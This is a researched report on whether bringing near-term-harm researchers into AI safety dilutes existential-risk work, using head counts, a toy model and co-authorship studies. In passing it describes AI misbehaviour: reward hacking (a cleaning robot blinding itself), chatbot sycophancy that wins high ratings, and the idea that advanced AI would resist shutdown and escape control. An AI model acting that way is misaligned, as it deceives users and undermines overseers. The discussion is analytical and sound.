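# Does bringing near-term harm researchers into AI safety weaken work on existential risk?

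## The two kinds of work and the worry about dilution

AI safety is a research field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. It began with a small group of people who feared above all that machines more capable than humans would escape control and kill everyone or permanently take control of humanity's future. The field has since grown quickly, and its name now often covers work on harms that AI causes today, such as biased decisions, fraud and unsafe products. Some people worry that this broadening dilutes the work on extinction, while others think the two kinds of work help each other. Many researchers on present harms complain instead that talk of extinction takes money and attention away from people AI already harms.

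In this report, existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is the broader risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death, whether or not humanity recovers. Near-term harms are those that AI systems already cause or will soon cause, including discrimination and loss of privacy. Alignment is research on making AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue the goals their designers or users intend.

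The two research communities are usually called "AI safety" and "AI ethics". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024) calls the difference mostly one of emphasis. Safety researchers concentrate on what happens once AI can rival humanity for control, while ethicists study bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and AI's energy use. The labels fit badly, since concern for people in the distant future is itself an ethical position, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary*. Biased policing software is also a safety matter for anyone it wrongly singles out.

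### Three projects

A technique called debate is a good example of work aimed at existential risk. Companies train chatbots partly on human judgements of their answers, which works because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. The method breaks down once the system has more knowledge than its judge. To address this, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that one AI system give an answer and a second system (often a copy of the first) argue against it. The human watches the exchange and decides which side won, without having to check the answer directly.

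Such a technique is hard to test because the systems it is meant for do not exist yet. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe one workaround, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model does better than a lay supervisor but worse than an expert. The supervisor tries to get good answers out of the model, and the expert then grades them. Researchers hope that whatever works here will also work where no expert exists.

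*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, belongs to the other kind of research. They audited commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph and found that it did worst on darker-skinned women. The products were on sale and the vendors could fix them, so people could see why the finding mattered without having a view about future AI.

Research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users, fits both descriptions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives. The flattering models left people less willing to repair the relationship, but participants rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it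 again. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) takes its title from its main result, which is based on five studies with 3,075 participants, one of them three weeks long.

Chatbot flattery harms consumers, but it is also an alignment problem. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that the cause lies partly in training data that reward agreeable answers. People give high ratings to answers that are bad for them, and a model trained on those ratings learns to please the rater. Debate aims to prevent the same failure in far more capable systems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sorts the research literature into categories of risk, and it lists sycophancy under safety and emotional over-reliance on AI under ethics. A person who studies flattering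 chatbots could appear under either heading or both, and such cases complicate any attempt to count the two kinds of researcher.

### How the division arose

The early writing on existential risk was theoretical. Steve Omohundro in 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2009 and Nick Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* reasoned about intelligent agents in general. In Häggström's account, much of the argument depends on two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very intelligent machine may not have good goals. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will want some of the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Together they suggest that a superintelligent machine would come into conflict with people unless someone had taken great care over its goals.

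In 2016 a group of researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley gave the subject a different footing. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour from badly designed machine-learning systems, and they illustrated five research problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster (negative side effects).
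- It earns its reward for a tidy room by switching off its own vision (reward hacking).
- It must tell a stray sweet wrapper from a stray phone without asking a human every time (scalable oversight).
- It experiments with its mop and puts it in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration).
- It carries habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

Amodei and colleagues deliberately left superintelligence out of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They wrote that extreme scenarios were unnecessary for a productive discussion of accidents and could make it needlessly speculative. A machine-learning student could now work on AI safety without having an opinion about extinction. Yet Christiano and Amodei, two of the paper's six authors, were also among the three who proposed debate as a safety method two years later. People interested in very advanced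 systems therefore did some of the earliest work to broaden the field.

Research on fairness developed alongside AI safety research, with its own institutions. *Concrete Problems* mentions fairness and privacy only to endorse such work and set it aside as a different class of problem. The conferences that became the main venues for AI ethics, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both started in 2018. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 942 FAccT papers and 833 AIES papers published by July 2025. Relations with the safety community were poor by 2022. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined OpenAI that year to work on safety, said the same year that he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near-synonyms until he learned that the two communities despised each other.

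The dispute became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit long concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Researchers on present harms objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected the harm the industry was already causing. A second public statement that spring, on the risk of extinction, drew similar objections, and a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. Governments, meanwhile, adopted the word "safety" and used it more broadly. Albergotti (2024) reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that the new US AI Safety Institute's remit ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. By the 2025 summit in Paris, policymakers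 had turned away from existential risk, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

People on both sides often describe the split as one between near-term and long-term issues. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object that these terms mix at least four dimensions, each a matter of degree. Researchers differ in the capabilities they study (current systems or much more advanced ones), the impacts they consider (immediate or far in the future), the certainty they require (well-understood problems or speculative ones) and the extremity of the harms they focus on (any size or only very large).

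A researcher might ask whether the hiring and credit-scoring software now in use could entrench inequalities for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone raise a similar question as an example of what the usual vocabulary obscures.

| Dimension | Her work | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Software already on the market | Near-term |
| Impacts | Effects across generations | Long-term |
| Certainty | Largely speculative | Long-term |
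| Extremity | Possibly society-wide and irreversible | Long-term |

A researcher who studies the long-term effects of current AI systems counts as near-term if we classify people by the systems they study, but as long-term if we classify them by the impacts they care about. Sandwiching experiments on today's chatbots are similarly hard to classify, because they use current systems but their purpose concerns future ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe most of their own work as concerning the medium- to long-term effects of near- to medium-term technology, which they thought people had neglected because of the two-camp picture.

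The vocabulary also leads people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the two sides really disagreed about whether the problem was important and tractable enough to work on already.

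Events since 2020 have strengthened the objection. Häggström proposes dropping "long-term" because many leading experts now expect the decisive advances in AI within years. Bristow and colleagues remark that the problems called "near-term", such as bias and discrimination, will not be over soon. Existential risk, as defined above, depends on how extreme the outcome is, not on when it happens. Better wording would not end the disagreement, though, because researchers would still have to choose between working on extreme problems and working on well-understood ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone themselves suspect that this tension is a central cause of the divide.

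### Whether safety should cover every harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask what "AI safety" should mean. Under the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. This includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation, but excludes, for instance, research on whether an institution has the right to use AI to govern people, which is not mainly about reducing harm. Under the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety deals exclusively or primarily with catastrophic harms from future systems. They find that many researchers profess something like the Safety Conception but talk and act according to the Catastrophic Conception.

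They prefer the broad definition, first because it describes the research better. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods mostly don't depend on the size of the harm. For example, when a language model produces hate speech or instructions for making bombs, both trace back to the text it learned from. Their other reasons are practical. If only future catastrophes count, a researcher with a result about a present-day model must also assume that it will carry over to later systems. Mostly those who already believe in catastrophic risk will bother to add this premise, so the narrow definition tends to exclude everyone else. It could also let companies talk about remote catastrophes while resisting regulation of what they sell now. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) adds that the narrow framing may turn people who doubt the existential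 predictions against safety measures in general.

Yudkowsky wants the two kinds of work to have separate names. He told Albergotti that stopping AI from killing everyone is a different problem from getting banks to use AI for fair loans, and that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also asked people to name their specific concern. Albergotti compared a catch-all safety field to a workplace-safety agency that also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. He also feared that work against bioweapons could lose political support once people associate it with disputes over the diversity of generated images. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, countered that work on safe algorithms had always had a broad scope. She said it was the British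 government that was changing it, by narrowing safety to technical questions about future systems.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that catastrophic risk would lose out in a broad field. They answer that it would lose only its automatic priority. A field that ranks projects by harm prevented will still put work on catastrophes first if that work prevents more harm than other work, though they suspect it does not. This is a fair answer about an ideal field, but people who fear dilution doubt that real fields rank projects that way. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own observation that technical work is much easier to do and assess on existing systems supports this doubt. Referees and funders who reward what they can assess will lean towards present systems, whether or not the most harm lies there.

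### Three meanings of dilution

"Dilution" can mean that existential-risk work becomes a smaller fraction of the field. Suppose 80 of a field's 100 researchers work on existential risk, and ten years later 200 of 1,000 do. The share has dropped from 80 to 20 per cent, but the number of people working on it has more than doubled.

Dilution can also mean that less effective work on existential risk gets done than would have been done without the newcomers. In the same field, the number of existential-risk researchers rose from 80 to 200. If it would have reached 300 without the newcomers, they lowered it by 100. If it would have stalled at 120, they raised it by 80. Head counts are a crude measure of effective work, since badly supervised people may accomplish little.

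Lastly, the word "safety" can change its meaning. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) apply a theory from psychology about how concepts of harm expand over time. They start from safety engineering, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment. They argue that "safety" in AI has since expanded to cover milder harms, such as lowered emotional wellbeing, and new kinds of harm, including both systemic injustice and existential risk. By the engineering definition, then, people who fear dilution are also using "safety" in an expanded sense. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, on the other hand, say that "AI safety" has referred to catastrophic risk for as long as the phrase has existed. Both accounts can be right, because engineers were using the word "safety" long before anyone spoke of "AI safety".

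Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the expansion is good or bad on balance. It may push developers to state exactly which harms they have guarded against, or it may leave the term too vague to use. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI summit had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The expansion can also be mistaken for dilution, because counting fairness research as AI safety lowers the share of existential risk even if every researcher keeps doing the same work. It can still lead to a real loss if a government or foundation that promised money for "AI safety" keeps its promise without paying for any work on extinction.

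### The complaint from the other side

For years before the 2023 letter, researchers on present harms had accused existential-risk work of crowding out their own. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls this the Distraction Argument, the claim that a focus on improbable disasters diverts talent, funding and attention from harms that fall mostly on marginalised communities. Bristow and colleagues report critics' complaints that the existential-risk camp has organised better, recruited more students and placed sympathisers in influential posts, and that governments have adopted its framing in their responses. Some on the existential-risk side deny that there is such an imbalance. AlgorithmWatch also works on present harms, but its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) is less critical. It takes long-term risks seriously and objects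 to making artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, the sole focus.

Häggström found that calls for the other side to give up the limelight came overwhelmingly from ethicists, though he had expected the two camps to accuse each other equally. The safety researchers he talked to hardly ever resented ethicists' work. His own sympathies lie mainly with safety, so his impression deserves some caution. He also points out that the complaint depends on the total amount of attention and money being fixed. If interest in one field raises interest in the consequences of AI generally, both fields may gain.

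The fear of dilution often rests on the same assumption, but with existential risk work as the loser. A survey of AI researchers from Responsible AI UK gives some support to each side. Only 3 per cent said that they worried most about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, against 11 per cent for malicious use and 9 per cent for misinformation. An ethicist can read this as proof that a small minority gets far too much of the attention. Someone who fears dilution can reply that newcomers drawn from such a population will mostly bring other concerns. Both complaints could be true, since they may concern different resources. Existential risk work could be losing experienced supervisors while research on present harms loses press coverage.

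## When a falling share means less work on existential risk

Determining whether newcomers have reduced the work on existential risk requires knowing how many people do that work, and nobody has a reliable count. The most widely used figures come from Stephen McAleese, who estimated the size of the AI safety field in 2022 and again in 2025. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, relies on his figures for its estimate that over a thousand people worked full-time on risks from advanced AI in 2025, up from a few dozen in 2017.

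### McAleese's two counts

McAleese counts in full-time equivalents (FTEs), each equal to one person's full-time work for a year or the same amount split among several people. For 2022 he listed the organisations he knew of and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety, using staff pages, publications, LinkedIn and conversations with employees. He then added about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees the list had missed. He defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and left out research on bias and self-driving cars. His total was about 400. The career-advice nonprofit's own estimate for that year was also 400, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 200 to 1,000.

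For 2025, he found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and made what he called an intuitive guess for each. His list had about 70 technical organisations and nearly 50 that work on policy, governance and advocacy.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical FTEs | 100 | 500 | 71% |
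| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

McAleese reports slower growth than the table shows. He fitted curves to the 2025 data and got 21 per cent a year for technical FTEs, 24 per cent for technical organisations and roughly 30 per cent for the non-technical side. His curves are too flat, because he counted each organisation at its 2025 size for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded, which is certainly wrong. The growth rates in the table are probably too high, since the 2025 list includes organisations that existed in 2022 but that he had overlooked. The 71 per cent figure is the least reliable, because the earlier count concentrated on research, while the later one includes campaign groups such as PauseAI and a regulator, the European AI Office.

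### People the counts missed

Several readers told McAleese that his numbers were too low. One of them, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, pointed out that he had counted people at AI safety organisations and left out academics who do the same research without using the label. By this reader's estimate, the Berkeley centre had about 18 technical FTEs, but McAleese listed 10. Many Chinese groups were missing too. Another reader noticed that McAleese raised his figures for past years with each revision, and inferred that the current technical figure might be 50 to 100 per cent too low, which would put the true number between 900 and 1,200. Part of the upward revision came from the change in how he filled in earlier years, which weakens that inference.

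Some mistakes inflated the total. One organisation, Apart Research, appeared twice. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge was listed with 25 FTEs, but one of its members thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the most advanced AI.

McAleese has not published a count for 2026, but the true number appears to be well above 1,100. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, has nearly 1,000 alumni in full-time AI safety roles, according to 80,000 Hours. If the whole field had 1,100 people, only about 100 of them could have entered without taking a BlueDot course, which is hard to believe of a field two decades old. Either many of those alumni work at places McAleese did not list, or the field has grown a lot since he counted. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* estimates that "only a few thousand people"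 focus on the most important challenges from AI, including people working against its misuse. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thinks the number working on misalignment alone is "thousands rather than tens of thousands". He also mentions newer estimates that 80,000 Hours commissioned but has not published.

### What the counts imply about the share

If all 400 people in the 2022 count worked on existential risk and none of them left, and everyone who joined later worked on something else, the share working on existential risk would have fallen from 100 per cent to 36 per cent (400 of 1,100) by 2025, while the number stayed at 400.

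The 36 per cent comes from a limiting case and should not be read as an estimate. McAleese chose organisations that contribute to making very advanced AI safe, or that work on its governance, so his total would not change if a university hired fifty people to study discrimination by hiring software. But his list includes some organisations known mainly for work on present harms, such as the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, with 15 FTEs each. Individual organisations also combine work on present harms and long-term risks. A reader of the 2022 count doubted that OpenAI had even ten people working entirely on long-term risks. Most of the technical FTEs in 2025 were in subjects such as language-model alignment, robustness and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), and a person can study any of these with either present harms or existential risk in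 mind.

### A simple model

Since the share reveals so little, the model below lists the ways newcomers could add to existential-risk work or subtract from it. It is simple bookkeeping and does not come from a published source.

X people work on existential risk, and they would all carry on if nobody else came. A newcomers then arrive to work on near-term harms. Four more quantities decide what happens to the total:

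- c is the fraction of newcomers who convert, meaning that they move to existential risk.
- d is the fraction of the original X who drift, meaning that they move to other problems, knowingly or not.
- t is transfer, the value of a year's work on near-term harms for reducing existential risk, as a fraction of the value of a year's direct work.
- q is output per person relative to what it was before the newcomers came. It falls below 1 if, for example, experienced researchers have less time for their own work, and it rises above 1 if newcomers bring better tools.

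The amount of work on existential risk afterwards is

W = q × [(1 − d)X + cA + t(dX + (1 − c)A)]

The first two terms in the square brackets count the original researchers who still work on existential risk and the newcomers who switched to it. The last term counts everyone working on near-term harms, discounted by t. The amount of work on existential risk has fallen if W is below X.

In a made-up example, 400 newcomers join 400 existential-risk researchers. A tenth of the newcomers convert to existential-risk work (c = 0.1), a twentieth of the original researchers drift to near-term work (d = 0.05), and near-term work is worth a tenth as much as direct work (t = 0.1). That leaves 420 people working directly on existential risk, made up of 380 original researchers and 40 newcomers. The other 380 people work on near-term harms and contribute the equivalent of 38 more. The share working on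 existential risk falls from 100 per cent to 52.5 per cent (420 of 800), but the work comes to 458 times q. This exceeds the original 400 as long as q stays above about 0.87, so output per person could fall by almost 13 per cent before the newcomers reduced the total.

When q is 1, each newcomer in this example adds an average of 0.19 of a researcher, partly through possible conversion and partly through transfer. Drift removes 0.045 of a researcher for each original researcher. More newcomers therefore mean more work. With 700 newcomers, the difference between McAleese's two totals, the share falls further, to 41 per cent, but the work rises to the equivalent of 515 researchers.

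The value of q would probably change as more people arrived. Going from 400 newcomers to 500 adds 19 units of work, but a 4 per cent drop in everyone's output is enough to cancel that. If supervision became scarce as the field grew, the first few hundred newcomers could therefore increase the work done on existential risk and the next few hundred could reduce it.

### When the amount falls

The amount of work on existential risk can fall even when more people do it. Suppose output per person drops to 0.8, perhaps because senior researchers now spend much of their week on supervision and hiring, and every other value in the example stays the same. The work then comes to 366, about 8 per cent less than at the start. The number of existential-risk researchers still rises from 400 to 420, so anyone tracking head counts would report growth.

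The amount can also fall even if output per person doesn't change. Suppose only 2 per cent of newcomers convert, 15 per cent of the originals drift towards problems that are easier to publish on or get funding for, and near-term work is worth a twentieth of direct work. Then 340 originals and 8 converts work on existential risk, and the other 452 people contribute as much as about 23 people working on it directly. Output per person would have to rise by 8 per cent to make up the loss.

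| Case | c | d | t | q | Newcomers | Share | People on existential risk | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | – | – | – | 1 | 0 | 100% | 400 | 400 |
| Main example | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 400 | 52.5% | 420 | 458 |
| Larger intake | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 700 | 41% | 450 | 515 |
| Lower output per person | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 400 | 52.5% | 420 | 366 |
| Few convert, many drift | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 | 400 | 43.5% | 348 | 371 |

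The case with the lowest share has the most work on existential risk. Two cases have the same share, but the work has risen in one and fallen in the other.

Much of the disagreement about dilution is over the value of t. Someone who thinks research on present harms does nothing for existential risk sets t at zero. With equal numbers of originals and newcomers and no change in output, the field then gains only if the conversion rate is higher than the drift rate. Someone who thinks the two kinds of work overlap heavily might set t at 0.5. The main example then yields 610, and output per person could fall by a third without a net loss. The formula also fits the complaint from researchers on present harms if X stands for them and A for people who arrive because of existential risk. Their worry is that d is large and q is falling.

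### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the field would have stayed at X without broadening, but some of the converts might have moved to existential-risk work anyway. If 20 of the 40 in the main example would have done so, the field would have reached 420 without broadening, and output per person could drop by only 8 per cent before there was a loss. Adjustments of this kind can be large. 80,000 Hours assumes that BlueDot's courses made each of the alumni who now hold AI safety jobs about 10 per cent more likely to join the field, so it credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, a tenth of the number of alumni in those jobs. The 10 per cent is a guess. The model can also understate the benefit of broadening. If a broader field makes the subject respectable, people who would otherwise have stayed out may go straight into existential-risk work, and the model does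 not count them among the newcomers' effects.

The model also treats people as interchangeable, while 80,000 Hours describes talent as heavy-tailed, meaning that the best people produce far more than their colleagues. One reader of McAleese's 2022 count applied Price's law, a rough rule that half of a field's output comes from the square root of its number of contributors, which for 400 people would be 20. In the main example 20 people drift, and their work counts as 20 units. If they were the 20 most productive, they would take 200 units with them, and the total would fall to about 296 even with q at 1. Price's law is too crude to support a forecast, but it matters a great deal which people drift. It also matters who converts, since one exceptional convert could produce more than dozens of ordinary ones.

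In 2022, McAleese expected output per person to hold steady as the number of contributors grew. He used Lotka's law, which describes how steeply the number of authors in a field falls as the number of articles per author rises. He fitted it to posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, and found that doubling the number of contributors doubled the number of posts. But this result follows from how he set up the calculation, which doubles the number of prolific authors along with everyone else. If newcomers are less experienced than existing contributors, or compete with them for the same few supervisors, the proportion of prolific authors will fall. McAleese also cautioned that more posts don't necessarily mean faster progress.

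Timing is missing as well. A trainee takes up a supervisor's hours this year but may make up for them three years later, so q could dip and then recover. How much the dip matters depends on how soon someone builds dangerous systems.

Later sections cover the evidence on these quantities. Career data from training programmes are relevant to conversion and drift, and the supply of mentors and money affects output per person. Drift also depends on which problems researchers choose, because a person can leave existential-risk work without changing jobs or even noticing. Transfer depends on whether methods that work against present harms still work on far more capable systems.

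### Growth in capabilities research

Existential-risk work can also shrink relative to capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful. A reader of McAleese's 2025 count thought capabilities research was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year, compared with McAleese's figure of 21 per cent for technical safety. The reader cited the number of machine-learning papers, which had roughly doubled every two years, and OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. 80,000 Hours also judges that the AI industry is growing faster than AI safety in both staff and funding.

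The largest companies have grown faster still. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the company's registration filing. Its staff grew about 2.7-fold a year. In March 2026 OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 within the year, according to a Financial Times story cited in Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026). An earlier analysis, *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, also found that staff at some frontier companies at least doubled every year.

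However, company head counts overstate the growth of research. Epoch AI, which keeps a database of head counts, cautions that many OpenAI employees work in support roles and that companies count staff differently. Semafor links OpenAI's hiring to a push to sell its products to businesses. Some of the new employees at both companies are safety researchers. Growth of 30 to 40 per cent is therefore a more sensible figure for capabilities research than the doubling of whole companies, though it is only a reader's rough estimate.

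If the number of capabilities researchers grew by 35 per cent a year and the number of safety researchers by 21 per cent, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers would halve in a little over six years. This would happen even if every safety researcher worked on existential risk, so it is a different problem from dilution. Newcomers may even slow the decline. Suppose the changes in the main example took one year, with no loss of output per person, while capabilities research grew by 35 per cent. Existential-risk work would fall by 15 per cent relative to capabilities research. Without the newcomers, it would have stayed at 400, a relative fall of 26 per cent.

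## How published research divides between safety and ethics

Counts of AI safety workers depend on which organisations someone chose to list. Published papers are a firmer record, because anyone can search them and each one names its authors. They show who works with whom, though not how many hours each person worked. If researchers on near-term harms were drawing existential-risk researchers into their projects, or learning from them, joint papers should be one of the signs.

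The main study of joint work between safety and ethics researchers is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller. They conclude that the researchers form two insular groups linked by only a few people, but their figures support a weaker conclusion.

### How Roytburg and Miller sorted the papers

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conference venues between 2020 and 2025. Most of the venues cover machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialise in ethics or in secure machine learning. From surveys of each field, they compiled 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and they kept any paper that matched at least one. On a test set of 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords matched 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but the false-positive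 rates were 41 and 56 per cent. To remove irrelevant papers, they had a language model judge whether each paper's main contribution belonged to either field. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to label each paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both. To label authors, they pooled the keywords from all of a person's papers.

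| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers (6,442) | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| All authors (20,690) | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| Authors with two or more papers (4,564) | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

The near-even split between papers is weak evidence of the relative size of the two fields, because it depends on how broad each keyword list is and which venues are in the sample. The twelve venues include two ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, whereas AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note.

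### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller report that, among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of co-author links join two people from the same group. This percentage is a measure of homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Of the links that involve a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent are with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2 per cent.

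With two groups of similar size, about half of the links would fall within a group by chance. To test whether 83.1 per cent is unusual, Roytburg and Miller compared it with null models, which are artificial networks in which people have no preference for co-authors from their own group. In one kind, they kept every co-author link but assigned the safety and ethics labels at random. In the other, they kept each person's number of links but changed whom the links led to. They generated a thousand networks of each kind, and the real network's share of within-group links was well above what chance produced.

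The method itself creates part of this gap, though. Co-authors share at least one paper, and its keywords count towards both of their labels. If two people have two papers each and wrote one of them together, half of each person's record is the same, regardless of whom they prefer to work with. Assigning labels at random removes this similarity, so the comparison makes the real network look more divided than it is.

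The bigger difficulty is that 51 per cent of these authors are mixed, which is hard to reconcile with Roytburg and Miller's description of the 83.1 per cent as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side. The three homophily percentages agree to the last decimal if every link joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each, which suggests that the calculation had no third category for mixed authors. But a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because the joint paper would appear in both records and one of the two would no longer be pure. Every link across the divide must therefore involve at least one mixed author whom the calculation assigned to a side. On this reading, 83.1 per cent means that people who lean one way mostly write with others who lean the same way, which is still a division but a much weaker one than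 the headline suggests.

Mixed authors are the largest group among people who publish repeatedly, at 51 per cent, but there are fewer of them than chance would produce. If authors drew their papers at random from the whole collection, 59 per cent of those with exactly two papers would be mixed (1 − 0.446² − 0.459² ≈ 0.59), and the share would be higher among those with three or more. A single paper that matches keywords from both lists is also enough to count an author as mixed, so the 51 per cent isn't evidence that the two fields mix freely.

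Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, linking any two that share an author. Homophily, the share of links that join papers from the same side, was 71.2 per cent overall but only 46.5 per cent for safety papers, so safety papers were linked to ethics papers slightly more often than to each other. They attribute the difference between the two networks to a small number of people whose papers connect both literatures.

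### The authors who link the groups

Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers and counted how many ran through the best-connected authors. The top 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0 per cent of the chains, and the top 5 per cent were on 88.1 per cent. The abstract attributes the 88.1 per cent figure to 5 per cent of papers, but the study measured authors. They conclude that exchange between the fields is fragile and depends on a handful of individuals.

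In the null models, which assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1 per cent of authors were still on 52.9 per cent of the chains and the top 5 per cent were on 86.4 per cent. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from the general shape of co-author networks, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else, rather than from anything specific to safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of chains running through the top 1 per cent fell to zero, but it also fell to zero in the random networks.

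*What holds AI safety together?*, a preliminary study by social science doctoral students of 200 safety papers, found that a few researchers with several affiliations also held the network within AI safety together. Losing them would presumably reduce contact within safety as well as with ethics.

The distance between researchers gives better evidence of a real gap. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were connected in five steps or fewer, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels were random. The gap is modest, however, and the share was lower still for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0 per cent.

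### Whether papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined 3,555 papers to see whether safety and ethics researchers read and respond to each other's work, which they can do without writing papers together. The ethics half is everything in the AIES and FAccT proceedings since 2018. The safety half is 1,780 papers from their own earlier review and from the publications of 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. The halves are nearly the same size because of the collection method.

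A language model read each paper, in full where a copy was available, and scored it on two scales. Engagement is how directly the paper addresses the tensions between safety and ethics, and integration is how far it combines the concerns of both. The scales had no middle value, so the model could not default to it in unclear cases. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated any score below 3 as low. High and low scores on the two scales give four modes.

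| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Disengaged papers make up 95.4 per cent of the total. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the other side, but the scores can't show whether anyone refused. A paper on noisy sensor readings scores low because ethics never comes up, and most papers in any two neighbouring fields would score low for the same reason. Without a comparable figure for, say, two branches of medicine, it's hard to know whether 95.4 per cent is high.

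Among the disengaged papers, a quarter of those on ethics and 40 per cent of those on safety refer to the other field, though usually only in passing.

To check the model's scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored only 272 papers themselves, made up of all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare modes and a random 100 of those it had marked disengaged. Their initial agreement with the model was mediocre, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but these later figures are not independent of the model. The small counts in the rare modes are also sensitive to error. If even 3 per cent of the papers marked disengaged were misclassified,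 correcting them would add about 100 papers to the 163 in the other modes.

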